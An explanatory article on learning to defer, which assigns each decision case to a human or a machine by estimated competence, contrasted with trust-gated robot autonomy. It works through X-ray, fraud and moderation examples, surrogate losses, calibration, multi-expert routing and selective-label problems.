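# Assigning each case to a human or a machine by competence instead of trust

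## What is the difference between routing by competence and gating by trust?

Competence routing divides work between a person and a machine when both can do it. Each *case*, an item that needs a decision, goes to whichever is more likely to get that case right. Trust-gated control divides the same work by raising or lowering the machine's authority according to an estimate of how much the operator trusts it. Competence routing developed in machine learning, mostly around classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. Trust-gated control is found mainly in robotics, where a person supervises machines while they act.

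A hospital that checks chest X-rays for pneumonia can give each film to a radiologist or a neural network, and it needs a way to decide which. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives this as a motivating example: networks can outperform radiologists at detecting pneumonia on these films, but many obstacles prevent full automation, and dividing the films between the two is a step short of it. Online platforms face the same choice with offensive posts, where an algorithm filters out those that are easy to detect and human moderators screen the rest.

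### The trust loop

Trust is a state of the operator. In *Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling*, Li and Zhang (2023) borrow a definition of trust from research on organisations: a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the one who trusts. Under this definition, a radiologist can trust a poor network or distrust a good one, because the expectation may be right or wrong.

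Trust-gated control is a feedback loop. The software estimates the operator's trust, compares it with a threshold, adjusts the machine's authority and then estimates trust again. In the hospital, the radiologist might rate her trust in the network from 1 to 10 each Monday, while the software counts how often she overrules it. If her estimated trust is above, say, 7, the network's reading stands unless she objects; below that, the network only offers a second opinion. If she overrules the network more often the following week, the software reduces its authority.

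Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, propose such a loop for robots in search and rescue. A questionnaire gives a baseline before the mission. Filling in forms during a rescue is impractical, so trust is then estimated from how often people override the robot, how closely they monitor it, how many tasks they hand it and how close to it they are willing to stand. If the team wears sensors, heart rate, skin conductance and gaze can add to the estimate. Because trust can't be observed directly, a probabilistic model uses these signs to keep a running estimate of it. The team plans beforehand the conditions under which the robot's autonomy changes.

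Li and Zhang measure a robot's authority by its autonomy level, which is one minus the probability that it follows a human instruction that contradicts its own reasoning. A robot at level 0.9 therefore obeys about one such instruction in ten. The simplest gate sets this level in proportion to estimated trust. But Li and Zhang point out that when trust is low, people may micromanage a capable robot or stop using it, and the team loses what the robot could have contributed. Other designs replace the threshold with a planner. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), for instance, the robot's planning model treats trust as a hidden variable and predicts how the robot's actions will change it.

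### A fresh comparison on every case

A *router* is the component that decides who takes a case; papers also call it the rejector or the deferral policy. For each film, a competence router compares the estimated probability that the network will read it correctly with the estimated probability that this radiologist will, which comes from a *human error model*. The router assigns the film to whoever has the higher probability, regardless of what the radiologist thinks of the network.

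Engineers can train a router, often together with the classifier, on past cases labeled with both the true answer and the human's answer. This is called *learning to defer*. Routing always picks one source to answer each case. *Combination* has the same aim but merges the human's and the machine's answers to the same case, for example by averaging their probabilities.

All of this requires *ground truth*, the correct answer to a case, which has to come from somewhere other than the human and the machine being compared. For pneumonia, it might come from a laboratory test or from how the illness later developed. If the hospital treated the radiologist's own reading as the truth, she would automatically score 100%, and the records would favour sending her every film. Often the only ground truth available is a better opinion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied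 the fact-checking of sentences written by a language model and took its correct answers from high-quality human raters. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) accepted only datasets whose labels were at least 90% accurate.

### One hundred films

Suppose the hospital has 100 films. Sixty are routine, and the network reads 98% of them correctly while the radiologist reads 90% correctly. The other forty are unusual, perhaps because of old scars or a patient who moved, and the network reads 60% of these correctly while the radiologist reads 85% correctly.

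| Kind of film | Films | Network right | Radiologist right | Router right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 60 | 58.8 | 54 | 58.8 |
| Unusual | 40 | 24 | 34 | 34 |
| Total | 100 | 82.8 | 88 | 92.8 |

The figures are averages over many such batches, hence the fractions. A router that can tell the two kinds apart sends the routine films to the network and the unusual ones to the radiologist, and gets 92.8 right. (A real router will mistake some films for the other kind, which eats into the gain.)

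Suppose a trust gate replaces the router, and the radiologist's trust is a single level that applies to every film. If her trust is high, the network reads every film and gets 82.8 out of 100 right. If it is low, she reads them all and gets 88 right. A middle level, at which the network reads a random half, would give 85.4. No level gives more than 88, however accurately the software measures her trust, because the level is the same for every film and can't indicate which ones the network should read. This is true even if her trust is fully justified. A radiologist who knows that she is right on 88% of films and the network on 82.8% will sensibly read every film herself, and she will still get 4.8 fewer right out of 100 than the router would.

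The problem is that the gate uses a single level of trust for all films. If she trusted the network on routine films and distrusted it on unusual ones, and the gate measured her trust separately for each kind, the gate would send every film where the router sends it and score the same 92.8. People's trust does seem to vary roughly this way. Webb and Hunt count capability among the components of trust, along with predictability and integrity, and they expect trust to shift with the situation. *When To Seek Help* (2024), a study of people supervising a robot, estimated from their behaviour that most were more likely to intervene when their trust was low, particularly on complex tasks.

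So the two methods can coincide, but they differ when trust changes for reasons unrelated to who would be right. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025), which draws on a study with 51 participants, classed most people's trust as ambivalent in its response to a machine's performance, about a third as pessimistic and a small remainder as optimistic. Two equally skilled radiologists could presumably watch the same network make the same errors and end up trusting it to different degrees. Gating by trust would then give the network different levels of authority in their two reading rooms, although the best allocation of films is the same in both.

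### What limits the gain

*Complementarity* means that human and machine together do better than the better of the two alone. For the films the bar is therefore the radiologist's 88. Jain and colleagues provide a real counterpart, with the machine as the stronger party. On 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini models, their AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and the majority vote of human raters 80.6%. Anyone choosing one source for the whole pile would choose the AI. Yet on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, it was right on only 60.5% and the humans on 71.3%, and handing those 280 to the humans brought the total to 89.3%. (Jain and colleagues chose a confidence cut-off that did best on these same sentences, which probably flatters the result a little.)

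In both examples, the gain over the machine alone equals the share of cases that go to the human times the human's advantage on those cases, so even a large advantage adds little when the human gets few cases. For the films, the gain is 40% times 25 points, or 10 points. For the sentences, it is about 15% times 11 points, or 1.6 points.

An *oracle router* is a hypothetical router that picks a correct answer whenever either source has one. Nobody can build one, because it would have to know the truth beforehand, but its accuracy is the upper limit for real routers. Shi and colleagues calculate that accuracy by adding the *opportunity*, the share of cases on which the machine is wrong and the human right, to the machine's own accuracy. They used 3,957 test items from the oversight of AI systems, including tasks such as spotting an unsafe plan or a deceptive answer. The AI was right on 65.3%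 of the items and committees of three human raters on 62.5%. The opportunity was 12.7%, so the oracle's accuracy is 78.0%. This is well above the accuracy of either source because the two often fail on different items.

For the X-rays, the ceiling depends on how far the network's and the radiologist's errors overlap, which can't be determined from the four accuracy figures. If the two err independently within each kind of film, the oracle gets about 97.5 right. If the weaker reader of each kind is right only when the stronger one is too, the oracle gets 92.8, the same as the ordinary router. To exceed 92.8, a router needs more than the kind of film to predict which reader will fail on each one.

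Such signs are usually confidence scores, which can be good in two senses. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a score is well calibrated, 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. *Discrimination* is how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. Its usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

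A network that gave every film 82.8% confidence would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling films apart, with an AUROC of 0.5. If it gave routine films 98% and unusual ones 60%, it would still be calibrated, and its AUROC would rise to 0.82. If it gave them 70% and 50% instead, the AUROC would stay at 0.82 because the order of the films would be the same, but the network would be poorly calibrated. A router comparing those figures with the radiologist's 90% and 85% would send her every film, and the total would drop back to 88.

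Rescaling a score can correct its calibration, but it does not change the AUROC if the cases stay in the same order. Shi and colleagues therefore warn that better calibration does not necessarily identify more errors. In their data, the models' stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 for Anthropic's Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini, which is better than chance but well short of reliable.

### From abstaining to deferring

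Competence routing developed from classifiers that can decline to answer. C. K. Chow analysed these in 1957, for machines that recognise printed characters, and again in 1970. If an error carries a penalty of 1 and declining carries a fixed penalty *c*, the machine should answer only when its confidence is at least 1 − *c*. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys later research and distinguishes two reasons to decline. A case may be ambiguous, as when healthy and sick patients have X-rays that look alike, so more training data of the same sort will not help. Or it may be novel, meaning it is too unlike the training data for the machine's answer to deserve much weight.

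The fixed cost *c* assumes that whatever happens after the machine declines is equally good or bad on every case. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) objected that in most real systems somebody still has to decide, and that person has weaknesses too. They imagined a model that detects melanoma poorly when the tumour lacks pigment. A model that can only abstain when uncertain will pass such cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. They therefore proposed predicting, case by case, whether the model or the person will do better, and called this learning to defer. They also proved that the older fixed-cost method is a special case of theirs, in which the person's expected loss is the same on every case.

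With the original X-ray figures, the two methods agree. If *c* is set at the radiologist's average error rate, 12%, the network abstains whenever its confidence is below 88%, which hands over all the unusual films and no others. But if she reads only 50% of the unusual films correctly, her average error rate rises to 26%. The network then abstains below 74% confidence and still hands over those forty films. She gets 20 of them right, where the network would have got 24. The abstaining system therefore gets 78.8 films right, four fewer than the network working alone, whereas a deferring system would have kept the films and stayed at 82.8.

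Montreuil (2026), in *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer*, still describes the task as allocating each input to the most reliable agent. He also writes that many current methods assume a single expert, that most ignore that the expert's behaviour may change over time, and that their performance degrades when new cases no longer resemble those in the training records.

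## How does a router decide who takes a case?

The machine's probability of being right on a case is the probability of its most likely answer. If an X-ray has a 40% chance of showing pneumonia, the machine's best answer is "no pneumonia", which has a 60% chance of being right. The router should defer, meaning hand the case to the human, when the human is more likely to be right than the machine. If they are equally likely to be right, it makes no difference who answers.

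Mozannar and Sontag prove that no rule using the same information makes fewer errors than giving each case to whoever is less likely to get it wrong. The team's error rate is the average, over all cases, of the error probability of whoever answers, so choosing the lower probability on every case gives the lowest average. On the 100 films, this rule produces the router's 92.8 correct readings.

### Deferring when unsure is a different rule

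A machine that abstains below 88% confidence, the cut-off used earlier, can go wrong in two directions. Here are four films:

| Film | Network's highest class probability | Radiologist's probability of being right | Abstaining below 88% | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 90% | Network | Network |
| 2 | 60% | 85% | Radiologist | Radiologist |
| 3 | 60% | 50% | Radiologist | Network |
| 4 | 95% | 99% | Network | Radiologist |

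On film 3, the rule makes the mistake already described and sends a hard film to the radiologist, who is even worse at it than the network. On film 4, it makes the opposite mistake and leaves the film with the network, which is rightly confident, even though the radiologist is better still. Moving the cut-off can't fix this, because films 2 and 3 have the same machine confidence but need different readers. Any rule based on that confidence alone gets one of them wrong.

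The human's probability can also change over time, for instance as a radiologist tires. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) keeps the same comparison but uses the human's current probability.

### Adding costs

So far a human reading has been free and all errors have been equally bad. Mozannar and Sontag allow for an extra charge each time the router consults the human, which in the comparison comes off her probability of being right. Say the hospital values her time at 5% of the cost of an error per film. Film 4 now stays with the network, since 99 − 5 is less than 95, while film 2 still goes to her. (A charge makes deferral rarer, but it puts no cap on the number of films she receives.)

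When some errors are worse than others, the human error model must predict which mistakes the radiologist makes as well as how many. Suppose a missed pneumonia has a loss of 10 and a false alarm has a loss of 1, and a film has a 20% chance of showing pneumonia. Answering "no pneumonia" has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 = 2, while answering "pneumonia" has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the network should answer "pneumonia" even though that is probably wrong. The radiologist reads 85% of such films correctly. If her errors are all false alarms, her expected loss is 0.15 and she should get the film. If they are all missed cases, it is 1.5 and the network should keep the film.

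*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule. Each available decision-maker has an expected loss on the case and a known fee, and the best router assigns the case to the one with the lowest total.

### What misrouting costs

The score of 92.8 also assumes that the router always recognises an unusual film. Suppose instead that it mistakes the kind of film with probability *e*, whichever kind it is. Sending a routine film to the radiologist costs 8 points of accuracy, and leaving an unusual one with the network costs 25. Over the whole batch, the expected loss is

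60 × 0.08 × *e* + 40 × 0.25 × *e* = 14.8*e*

and the team gets 92.8 − 14.8*e* films right. With 10% misrouting that is still 91.3. At about 32% the team is level with the radiologist working alone, and beyond that it does worse than she would. At 50% the router is tossing a coin and gets 85.4, the same as a trust gate that gives the network a random half of the films.

Leaving an unusual film to the network is a worse mistake than sending an ordinary one to the radiologist, so the router should lean towards deferring. If a film has probability *u* of being unusual, the network reads it correctly with probability 0.98 − 0.38*u* and the radiologist with probability 0.90 − 0.05*u*. The radiologist is more likely to be right once *u* passes about 24%, so the best rule is to defer every film above that threshold.

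This also gives some protection against bad sorting. Suppose the software that sorts the films is wrong 40% of the time. Then 31% of the films it marks as routine are actually unusual. A router that accounts for this will defer the films marked routine as well, so the radiologist will read everything and the team will score 88. The team scores below 88 only if the router doesn't account for how often the labels are wrong.

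### Training on a stand-in for the error count

A router has to learn these probabilities from records of past cases, and obtaining those records is a separate problem. Training starts from the team's *0-1 loss*, which is the number of errors the team makes. A film adds 1 to the loss if the router gives it to the network and the network is wrong, or if the router defers it to the radiologist and the radiologist is wrong. Otherwise it adds 0.

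Engineers can't train a neural network directly on this count of errors. Training makes small changes to the network's weights in whichever direction lowers the loss. A tiny change almost never turns a wrong reading into a right one, so the count usually stays the same, occasionally jumps, and doesn't show which direction to take. Engineers therefore minimise a *surrogate loss*, a smooth formula that stands in for the count. A surrogate is *consistent* if the model that minimises it, out of all conceivable models, also minimises the number of errors.

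An inconsistent surrogate can train a system never to defer. This happened when Mozannar and Sontag used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs of ten kinds of object, to test their own extension of the loss that Madras and colleagues had proposed in 2018. During training, the classifier's loss fell towards zero while the loss for deferring stayed constant, so the system always got a lower loss by classifying a photograph itself than by deferring.

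Their own surrogate treats "defer" as one more class. A classifier for *K* classes normally has *K* outputs, which are positive numbers that add up to 1. Theirs has *K* + 1, so the X-ray network would have three: pneumonia, no pneumonia and defer. The loss on one training film is

−log(output for the true class) − log(output for "defer")

where the defer term counts only if the human read that film correctly. Each term is close to zero when its output is close to 1 and grows without limit as its output approaches zero. When the radiologist was wrong, training therefore raises the output for the true class, as it would in any classifier. When she was right, it tries to raise both the true class and "defer", and these compete because the outputs must add up to 1.

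It is not obvious that this competition ends in the right place, but the proof is short. Take all the films that look the same to the network. Let *p*ₖ be the probability of class *k* on these films and *h* the probability that the human is right. Let *q*ₖ be the network's output for class *k* and *d* its output for "defer". The average loss on these films is

−Σ *p*ₖ log *q*ₖ − *h* log *d*

where Σ means a sum over the classes. Each output thus has a weight, which is *p*ₖ for a class and *h* for "defer". Now move a sliver of output from one option to another. The loss changes at a rate of weight divided by output, so the move helps whenever the receiving option has the higher ratio. At the minimum no move helps, which means that the ratio is the same for every option and each output equals its weight divided by one common number. Since the outputs add up to 1, that number is the sum of the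 weights. The class probabilities sum to 1 and the human adds *h*, so

*q*ₖ = *p*ₖ / (1 + *h*) and *d* = *h* / (1 + *h*).

All the outputs have the same denominator, so "defer" is the largest exactly when *h* is larger than every *p*ₖ, which is the best rule again. On film 2 the weights are 0.60, 0.40 and 0.85. Dividing by their sum, 1.85, gives outputs of 0.32, 0.22 and 0.46, so the film goes to the radiologist. On a routine film with weights 0.98, 0.02 and 0.90, the outputs are 0.52, 0.01 and 0.47, so it stays with the network.

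### When the human appears to be 150% accurate

Rearranging the same formula gives an estimate of the human's accuracy from the defer output: *h* = *d* / (1 − *d*). Because *h* cannot exceed 1, a perfectly trained network never has a defer output above one half. But the network's design does not enforce that limit, so *d* can be anywhere between 0 and 1. At *d* = 0.6, for example, the formula gives an impossible accuracy of 150%.

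Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, trained such a system on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five of the classes and 20% of the time on the other five. The estimate of the expert's accuracy was above 1 for 39.4% of the test photographs. Capping those values at 1 still left an average gap of 7.58 percentage points between estimated and observed accuracy.

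They also give an example that suggests why training overshoots. If the expert is perfect and a two-class classifier can only guess, the ideal outputs are ¼ for each class and ½ for "defer". Because the expert is so much better, one would expect a "defer" output close to 1. A network that drifts toward 1 still routes correctly, but its estimate of the human's accuracy becomes meaningless.

A router that simply picks the largest output can route cases correctly even if its outputs aren't actual probabilities. But a hospital that wants to subtract a charge for the radiologist's time needs the actual probability, and so does a radiologist who wants to know how risky her share of the films is.

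Verma and Nalisnick's fix is a *one-versus-all* loss. The network still has *K* + 1 outputs, but each is now a separate yes-or-no prediction between 0 and 1, and they don't have to add up to 1. The defer output directly estimates the probability that the human is right, so the estimate can't fall outside the valid range. The average gap fell to 3.01 points, and the method was about as accurate as the original or better in tests ranging from hate speech to galaxies and skin lesions. The loss is also consistent, but the class scores are no longer a proper set of probabilities, since several classes can each score above 50%.

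Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) show in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* that the original design gives impossible estimates because it treats "defer" as interchangeable with the classes, not because it uses softmax, a function that makes the outputs add up to 1. They prove that any consistent loss of this type with the same symmetry has the same defect. "Defer" differs from the classes because exactly one class is true, while the human may be right or wrong whichever class it is. Their version keeps softmax for the classes and estimates the human's accuracy with a separate function that cannot exceed 1.

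### Training together or one after the other

Mozannar and Sontag's method trains the classifier and the router together. A simpler approach is to train the classifier on the correct answers as if there were no human, train another model to predict when the human is right, and compare the two models' confidence on each case. With unlimited data and flexible enough models, this also produces the best rule. But a classifier trained alone may use its capacity to fit cases that the human would handle anyway.

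Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with two groups of patients and a classifier that can only draw a straight line between sick and healthy. The human is perfect on the larger group, where no straight line works. A classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups and is likely to end up with a line that suits neither. One trained jointly can fit its line to the smaller group and leave the larger one to the human.

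In 200 such simulated trials, joint training beat the comparison of confidences by 6.4 percentage points on average. This advantage appeared only when Mozannar and Sontag switched off the class term on cases the human got right, a kind of reweighting that Verma and Nalisnick note makes the loss inconsistent. Joint training also helped when data were scarce. With 2,000 training photographs from CIFAR-10, it reached 70.1%, against 62.3% for the comparison of confidences, but with the full training set its lead averaged only about one point.

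The lead shrinks further on realistic tasks. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) compared seven methods, including their own new joint method, on nine tasks with real human answers. For spotting a collapsed lung on an X-ray, comparing confidences scored 97.8% and their method 97.6%. For clouded areas of lung, the scores were 90.5% and 91.3%. Surprisingly, the plain abstaining machine had the highest score on four of the nine tasks. Films like 3 and 4 presumably matter less in these datasets than in theory, perhaps because people do better on most of the cases where the machine is unsure.

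I would not read much into the rankings, though, because three of those four wins came from a single set of 1,200 photographs. About 240 of those formed the test set, so one photograph changes a score by 0.4 points. Mozannar and colleagues recommend trying the comparison of confidences before anything more elaborate.

Sometimes joint training isn't possible, for instance because the hospital bought its network and can't retrain it. The router then treats the network as one more expert with a fixed record. In the standard method that Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues describe, the router has one output per decision-maker, and training raises the outputs of those who did well on each case. If all errors count equally and nobody charges a fee, the argument about weights and ratios still applies. On film 2, the outputs settle at 0.60/1.45 = 0.41 for the network and 0.85/1.45 = 0.59 for the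 radiologist.

Routing by accuracy can also widen the gap in false-positive rates between groups. Mozannar and Sontag tested a classifier of offensive tweets that wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than others. The gap between the two false-positive rates was 0.226. They paired the classifier with a simulated human whose gap was 0.03. When the router compared confidences, the team's gap was 0.449, about twice the classifier's own.

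### Why a perfect pair can be hard to find

Consistency guarantees assume that training can choose from all conceivable models, but in practice it chooses from a limited set. Human answers are expensive, so there are often few records to train on, and engineers then prefer *linear* models, which add up weighted features of a case and check whether the total passes a threshold. Mozannar and colleagues studied how hard it is to find a good linear classifier and a good linear router together.

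For a linear classifier on its own, the problem is easy if a perfect one exists, because a standard method called linear programming finds it quickly. For the pair, they proved that the problem is NP-hard even when a perfect pair exists. No algorithm can be sure of finding, in a reasonable time, a pair that does even slightly better than a coin toss on a yes-or-no task, unless NP = RP. (That equation would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for a huge class of problems that look intractable, and few computer scientists believe it.)

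The proof uses a human who always answers "no". The team then answers "yes" only when the router sends the case to the classifier and the classifier says "yes", so both weighted totals have to fall on the right side of their thresholds. Finding the router and classifier therefore means finding two thresholds that together pick out the "yes" cases. Khot and Saket had already shown in 2011 that this problem is intractable.

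This is a result about the worst case, and particular datasets may be much kinder. Mozannar and colleagues offer two ways forward. One is an exact search with commercial optimisation software, which works for moderately sized problems and can include constraints, such as equal error rates across groups. The other is a new surrogate:

−2 log(output for the true class + output for "defer")

where the defer output counts only if the human was right. The two outputs now sit inside one logarithm, so on a case the human got right, the model can raise either of them and doesn't have to do both. If a perfect pair exists, minimising this loss finds it. The catch is that the loss is not convex, meaning that training can get stuck in a dip that isn't the lowest point. In their simulations it mostly didn't.

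On simulated data where a perfect pair of linear classifier and router exists, the older loss from Madras and colleagues was the most accurate at 99.2%, followed by the new loss at 97.9%, comparing confidences at 91.8%, and Mozannar and Sontag's loss at 89.1%. On CIFAR-10 photographs, however, the older loss reached 55.0%, while the new loss reached 79.5%. On noisier simulated data, where the lowest achievable error was 7.5%, the exact search had an error of 11.2%, compared with 17.8% for the new loss and 21.4% for the best earlier method.

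In 2023, researchers were still looking for a surrogate loss that is consistent and also finds a perfect pair within a limited class of models. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) proves both properties for a loss that trains a router over several fixed experts.

### Several experts

The best rule barely changes when several people are available. The router compares the machine's highest class probability with the highest probability that any one person is right, and sends the case to whichever is higher. Training is harder. The obvious extension of Mozannar and Sontag's loss gives each person a defer output and adds a term for each one who was right, so the outputs' common denominator grows from 1 + *h* to 1 plus the sum of everyone's probabilities of being right. On film 2, the gap between "defer" and the best class is 0.14 with one radiologist but 0.03 with eight equally good ones.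 The correct choice still has the largest output, but a small training error is now enough to reverse the order.

*When More Experts Hurt* (2026) shows that this loss leaves the classifier undertrained. With a single expert, this happens only under extra assumptions, but with several, summing their terms in the loss is enough to cause it. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) shows that a training case has seven times its normal influence if six of eight experts get it right. Such cases tend to be easy, so training concentrates on films that anyone could read rather than those where the choice of reader matters.

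*When More Experts Hurt* proposes a remedy called PiCCE, which adds a term for only one correct expert per case, the one whose output is already highest. PiCCE consistently outperformed earlier methods in the paper's tests. But Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues point out that training then lowers the output of every other correct expert. If two radiologists are equally good but one starts with a slightly higher output, her lead can grow until the router stops sending cases to her colleague. In their simulation with a rare specialist, PiCCE never chose the specialist on cases that several experts could answer.

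Other researchers have focused on guarantees. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) proves bounds for a family of losses that train the classifier and the router together. Such a bound limits how many extra errors the team can make when training stops short of the minimum loss. The earlier bounds that Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues compare loosen as the number of experts grows.

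In their own proposal, the classes share a softmax, each expert has an independent output for the probability that the expert is right, and the router compares the results. Their bound does not loosen as experts are added, provided that each expert keeps the same weight in training. The classifier's part of the loss no longer depends on the human answers, so the method is close to the old comparison of confidences, except that the classifier and the expert outputs may share a network. It presumably also gives up some of the benefit of a classifier that adapts to the people it works with.

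In tests on CIFAR-10 with up to 32 simulated experts who largely duplicated one another, the method scored about 92% throughout, roughly one point above the classifier alone. PiCCE scored about 86%, and the asymmetric softmax of Cao and colleagues fell from 86% with eight experts to 78% with 32. The method's inventors ran these tests, just as PiCCE's inventors ran the ones that favoured PiCCE. In predicting forest types with five other models as the experts, however, the team scored 93.4% and its classifier 94.1%. If both figures cover the same cases, deferral made the team slightly worse.

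Some recent methods change what the router chooses. Montreuil has developed versions that send a case to the best few experts instead of one. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues let the router choose both an expert and a piece of extra information to acquire for that expert, and they found that training these two choices by multiplying their losses can fail. For example, one expert might have an expected cost of 0.10 without the information and 0.90 with it, while another costs 0.20 either way. The right choice is the first expert without the information, but the multiplied loss can favour the second expert, because the 0.90 option lowers the first expert's score even though nobody would use it.

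A router can also work without training. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for "Learning" to Defer?*, start from a fixed classifier and use conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of plausible answers containing the true one with a chosen probability. If the set has a single answer, the machine gives it. If it has several, say "cat" and "dog", the case goes to the person with the best record of telling those answers apart. When the staff changes, the system needs only the newcomers' records.

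This method reached accuracies of up to 99.6% and 99.4% on two sets of photographs with real human labels. However, Bary and colleagues reported the setting that gave the highest accuracy, and they knew each person's record from almost the whole dataset. Deferral still depends only on the machine's uncertainty, so a case like film 3 would go to a person even if everyone available was worse at it than the machine.

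## What data does a router need about the people and the task?

The standard way to train a router uses three things from each past case: its features, its true answer, and the answer given by the person the router could send it to. *Features* are whatever the machine can use as input, such as the pixels of an X-ray or the amount and time of a card payment. For one X-ray, the record might be the image, the true answer "pneumonia", and the radiologist's answer "no pneumonia". Unlike a router trained this way, a trust gate can work without the true answers.

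Few organisations have such records. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, using the example of screening online purchases for fraud. A model handles thousands of purchases a day, and human analysts look at perhaps 5% of them, the hardest ones for the model, so the other 95% have no human answer. To fill that gap, the company would have to pay people to check purchases that don't otherwise need human review.

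Mozannar and Sontag suggested filling the gap by training a model of the humans on the cases they did answer and using it to guess their answers to the rest. Leitão and colleagues object that this fails when the answered cases differ from the unanswered ones, as they do here, because the analysts saw only hard purchases. An analyst who gets 70% of those right may be nearly perfect or careless on easy ones, and the records don't show which. For the same reason, a company that already defers its low-confidence cases can't train a better router on the resulting records. It also can't use them to keep the router up to date as fraudsters change tactics and people's accuracy changes. Giving analysts a small random sample of purchases as well, whatever the model's confidence, would remove the mismatch, though some of the reviews would be dull.

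This data is harder to collect for a team than for one person, because the standard methods need every person's answer to every case to learn who is best at what. If ten analysts all review each deferred purchase, the team gets through a tenth as many purchases as it would with one analyst on each.

### When the people being judged also supply the truth

The correct answers can be as hard to get as the human ones. A company that wants to automate part of its hiring may have no outside source of correct answers, so it asks its own employees to label the first applications, and the same employees later receive the applications that the machine defers. Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2022) studied this arrangement in *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines*. During training, the team's answer counts as the truth, and whoever agreed with it gets credit.

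Suppose 75% of the employees are always right about applicants from group A and can only guess about group B, and the reverse is true of the other 25%. If a randomly chosen employee handles each application, the team is right on 87.5% of group A (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5) and 62.5% of group B. The answer recorded as correct for group B is therefore wrong 37.5% of the time, and each error counts against the employees who were right. Keswani and colleagues prove that further training on such answers does not narrow the 25-point gap.

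Their remedy is to start from some outside knowledge of who suits which cases. A platform might first match posts to moderators who write in the same dialect, or test every moderator on a few posts with carefully checked labels. They tried this on 25,000 tweets in two dialects, with 40 simulated moderators, most of whom were better at the same dialect. Random committees of five were right on 66% of posts in the worse-served dialect and 87% in the other. When training began with just two suitable moderators identified for each dialect, the figures were 72% and 88%. (The paper gives standard English as the worse-served dialect, but three quarters of its simulated moderators were better at standard English, so the labels may be swapped.)

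### Outcomes that only one decision reveals

When the true answer for a case depends on a later event, the decision can prevent anyone from observing it, a problem called *selective labels*. A shop learns whether a purchase was fraudulent only if it lets the purchase through, and a court learns whether a defendant would be rearrested only if it grants bail.

Take two fraud analysts who each receive 100 purchases at random from the same stream. In each batch 40 purchases are fraudulent.

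| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds declined | 35 | 39 |
| Honest purchases declined | 15 | 41 |
| Frauds accepted | 5 | 1 |
| Honest purchases accepted | 45 | 19 |
| Accuracy on all purchases | 80% | 58% |
| Accuracy on accepted purchases | 90% | 95% |

The company can calculate only the last row. A router trained on it would prefer analyst B, who turned away 41 honest customers, because the company's data don't record those mistakes.

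Leitão and colleagues point out that an organisation can still use these records to compare how many cases each person declines with how many bad ones they miss. Analyst A declines 50 purchases and misses 5 frauds, while analyst B declines 80 and misses 1. The company can then decide whether stopping four more frauds is worth turning away thirty more purchases. This comparison is fair only because both analysts received the same mix of cases.

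*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) covers a newer form of the problem, in which human experts back up a language model. The router receives the correct answer only for queries it defers, and only after they have waited in the expert's queue. If it stops deferring some kind of query, it also stops getting data on whether the model handles that kind well.

### Proxies and value judgements

Even an outcome that is visible for every case may be a proxy, a stand-in for what matters. Rearrest is used as a proxy for reoffending, but it also depends on where the police patrol. If the police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, a judge who predicted reoffending perfectly would look inaccurate in the records, and the router would favour whichever judge or model best predicts rearrest. Collecting more records of the same kind would not fix this, because it would only measure more precisely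 how well each one predicts rearrest.

A proxy can also contain a value judgement. Gao and Yin (2025), in *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*, score stroke treatments by combining death, a further stroke, a blood clot in the lung and recovery into one number. Any such score has to set how much each outcome matters relative to the others, and different weights could change which treatment counts as right and therefore which doctor counts as competent.

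There may be no agreed answer about whether a post is offensive. If 60% of moderators find a post offensive and the majority sets the label, the other 40% are recorded as wrong. The router then learns to favour people who share the majority's view. The platform may want that, but it has to decide whose standards to apply, because data on accuracy can't settle that question.

### Learning from what happened

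One way to handle selective labels is to train the router on the payoffs of past actions instead of on true answers. Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023) do this in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, using records of the case, the action that a person took and the payoff that followed. They reweight the records to estimate how a machine would have done with different actions. If analysts accepted only one in five purchases of a certain kind, each accepted one counts five times in the estimate of what would happen if the machine accepted them all.

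This works under two main conditions. The records must include everything that influenced both the action and the payoff, and every action must have had some chance of being taken on every kind of case. If the analysts always decline a certain kind of purchase, the records contain no accepted ones to reweight. For such cases, Gao and colleagues propose assuming that the experts' unanimous choice is correct. They show that, with enough data, the resulting bias is no larger than the experts' own error on those cases.

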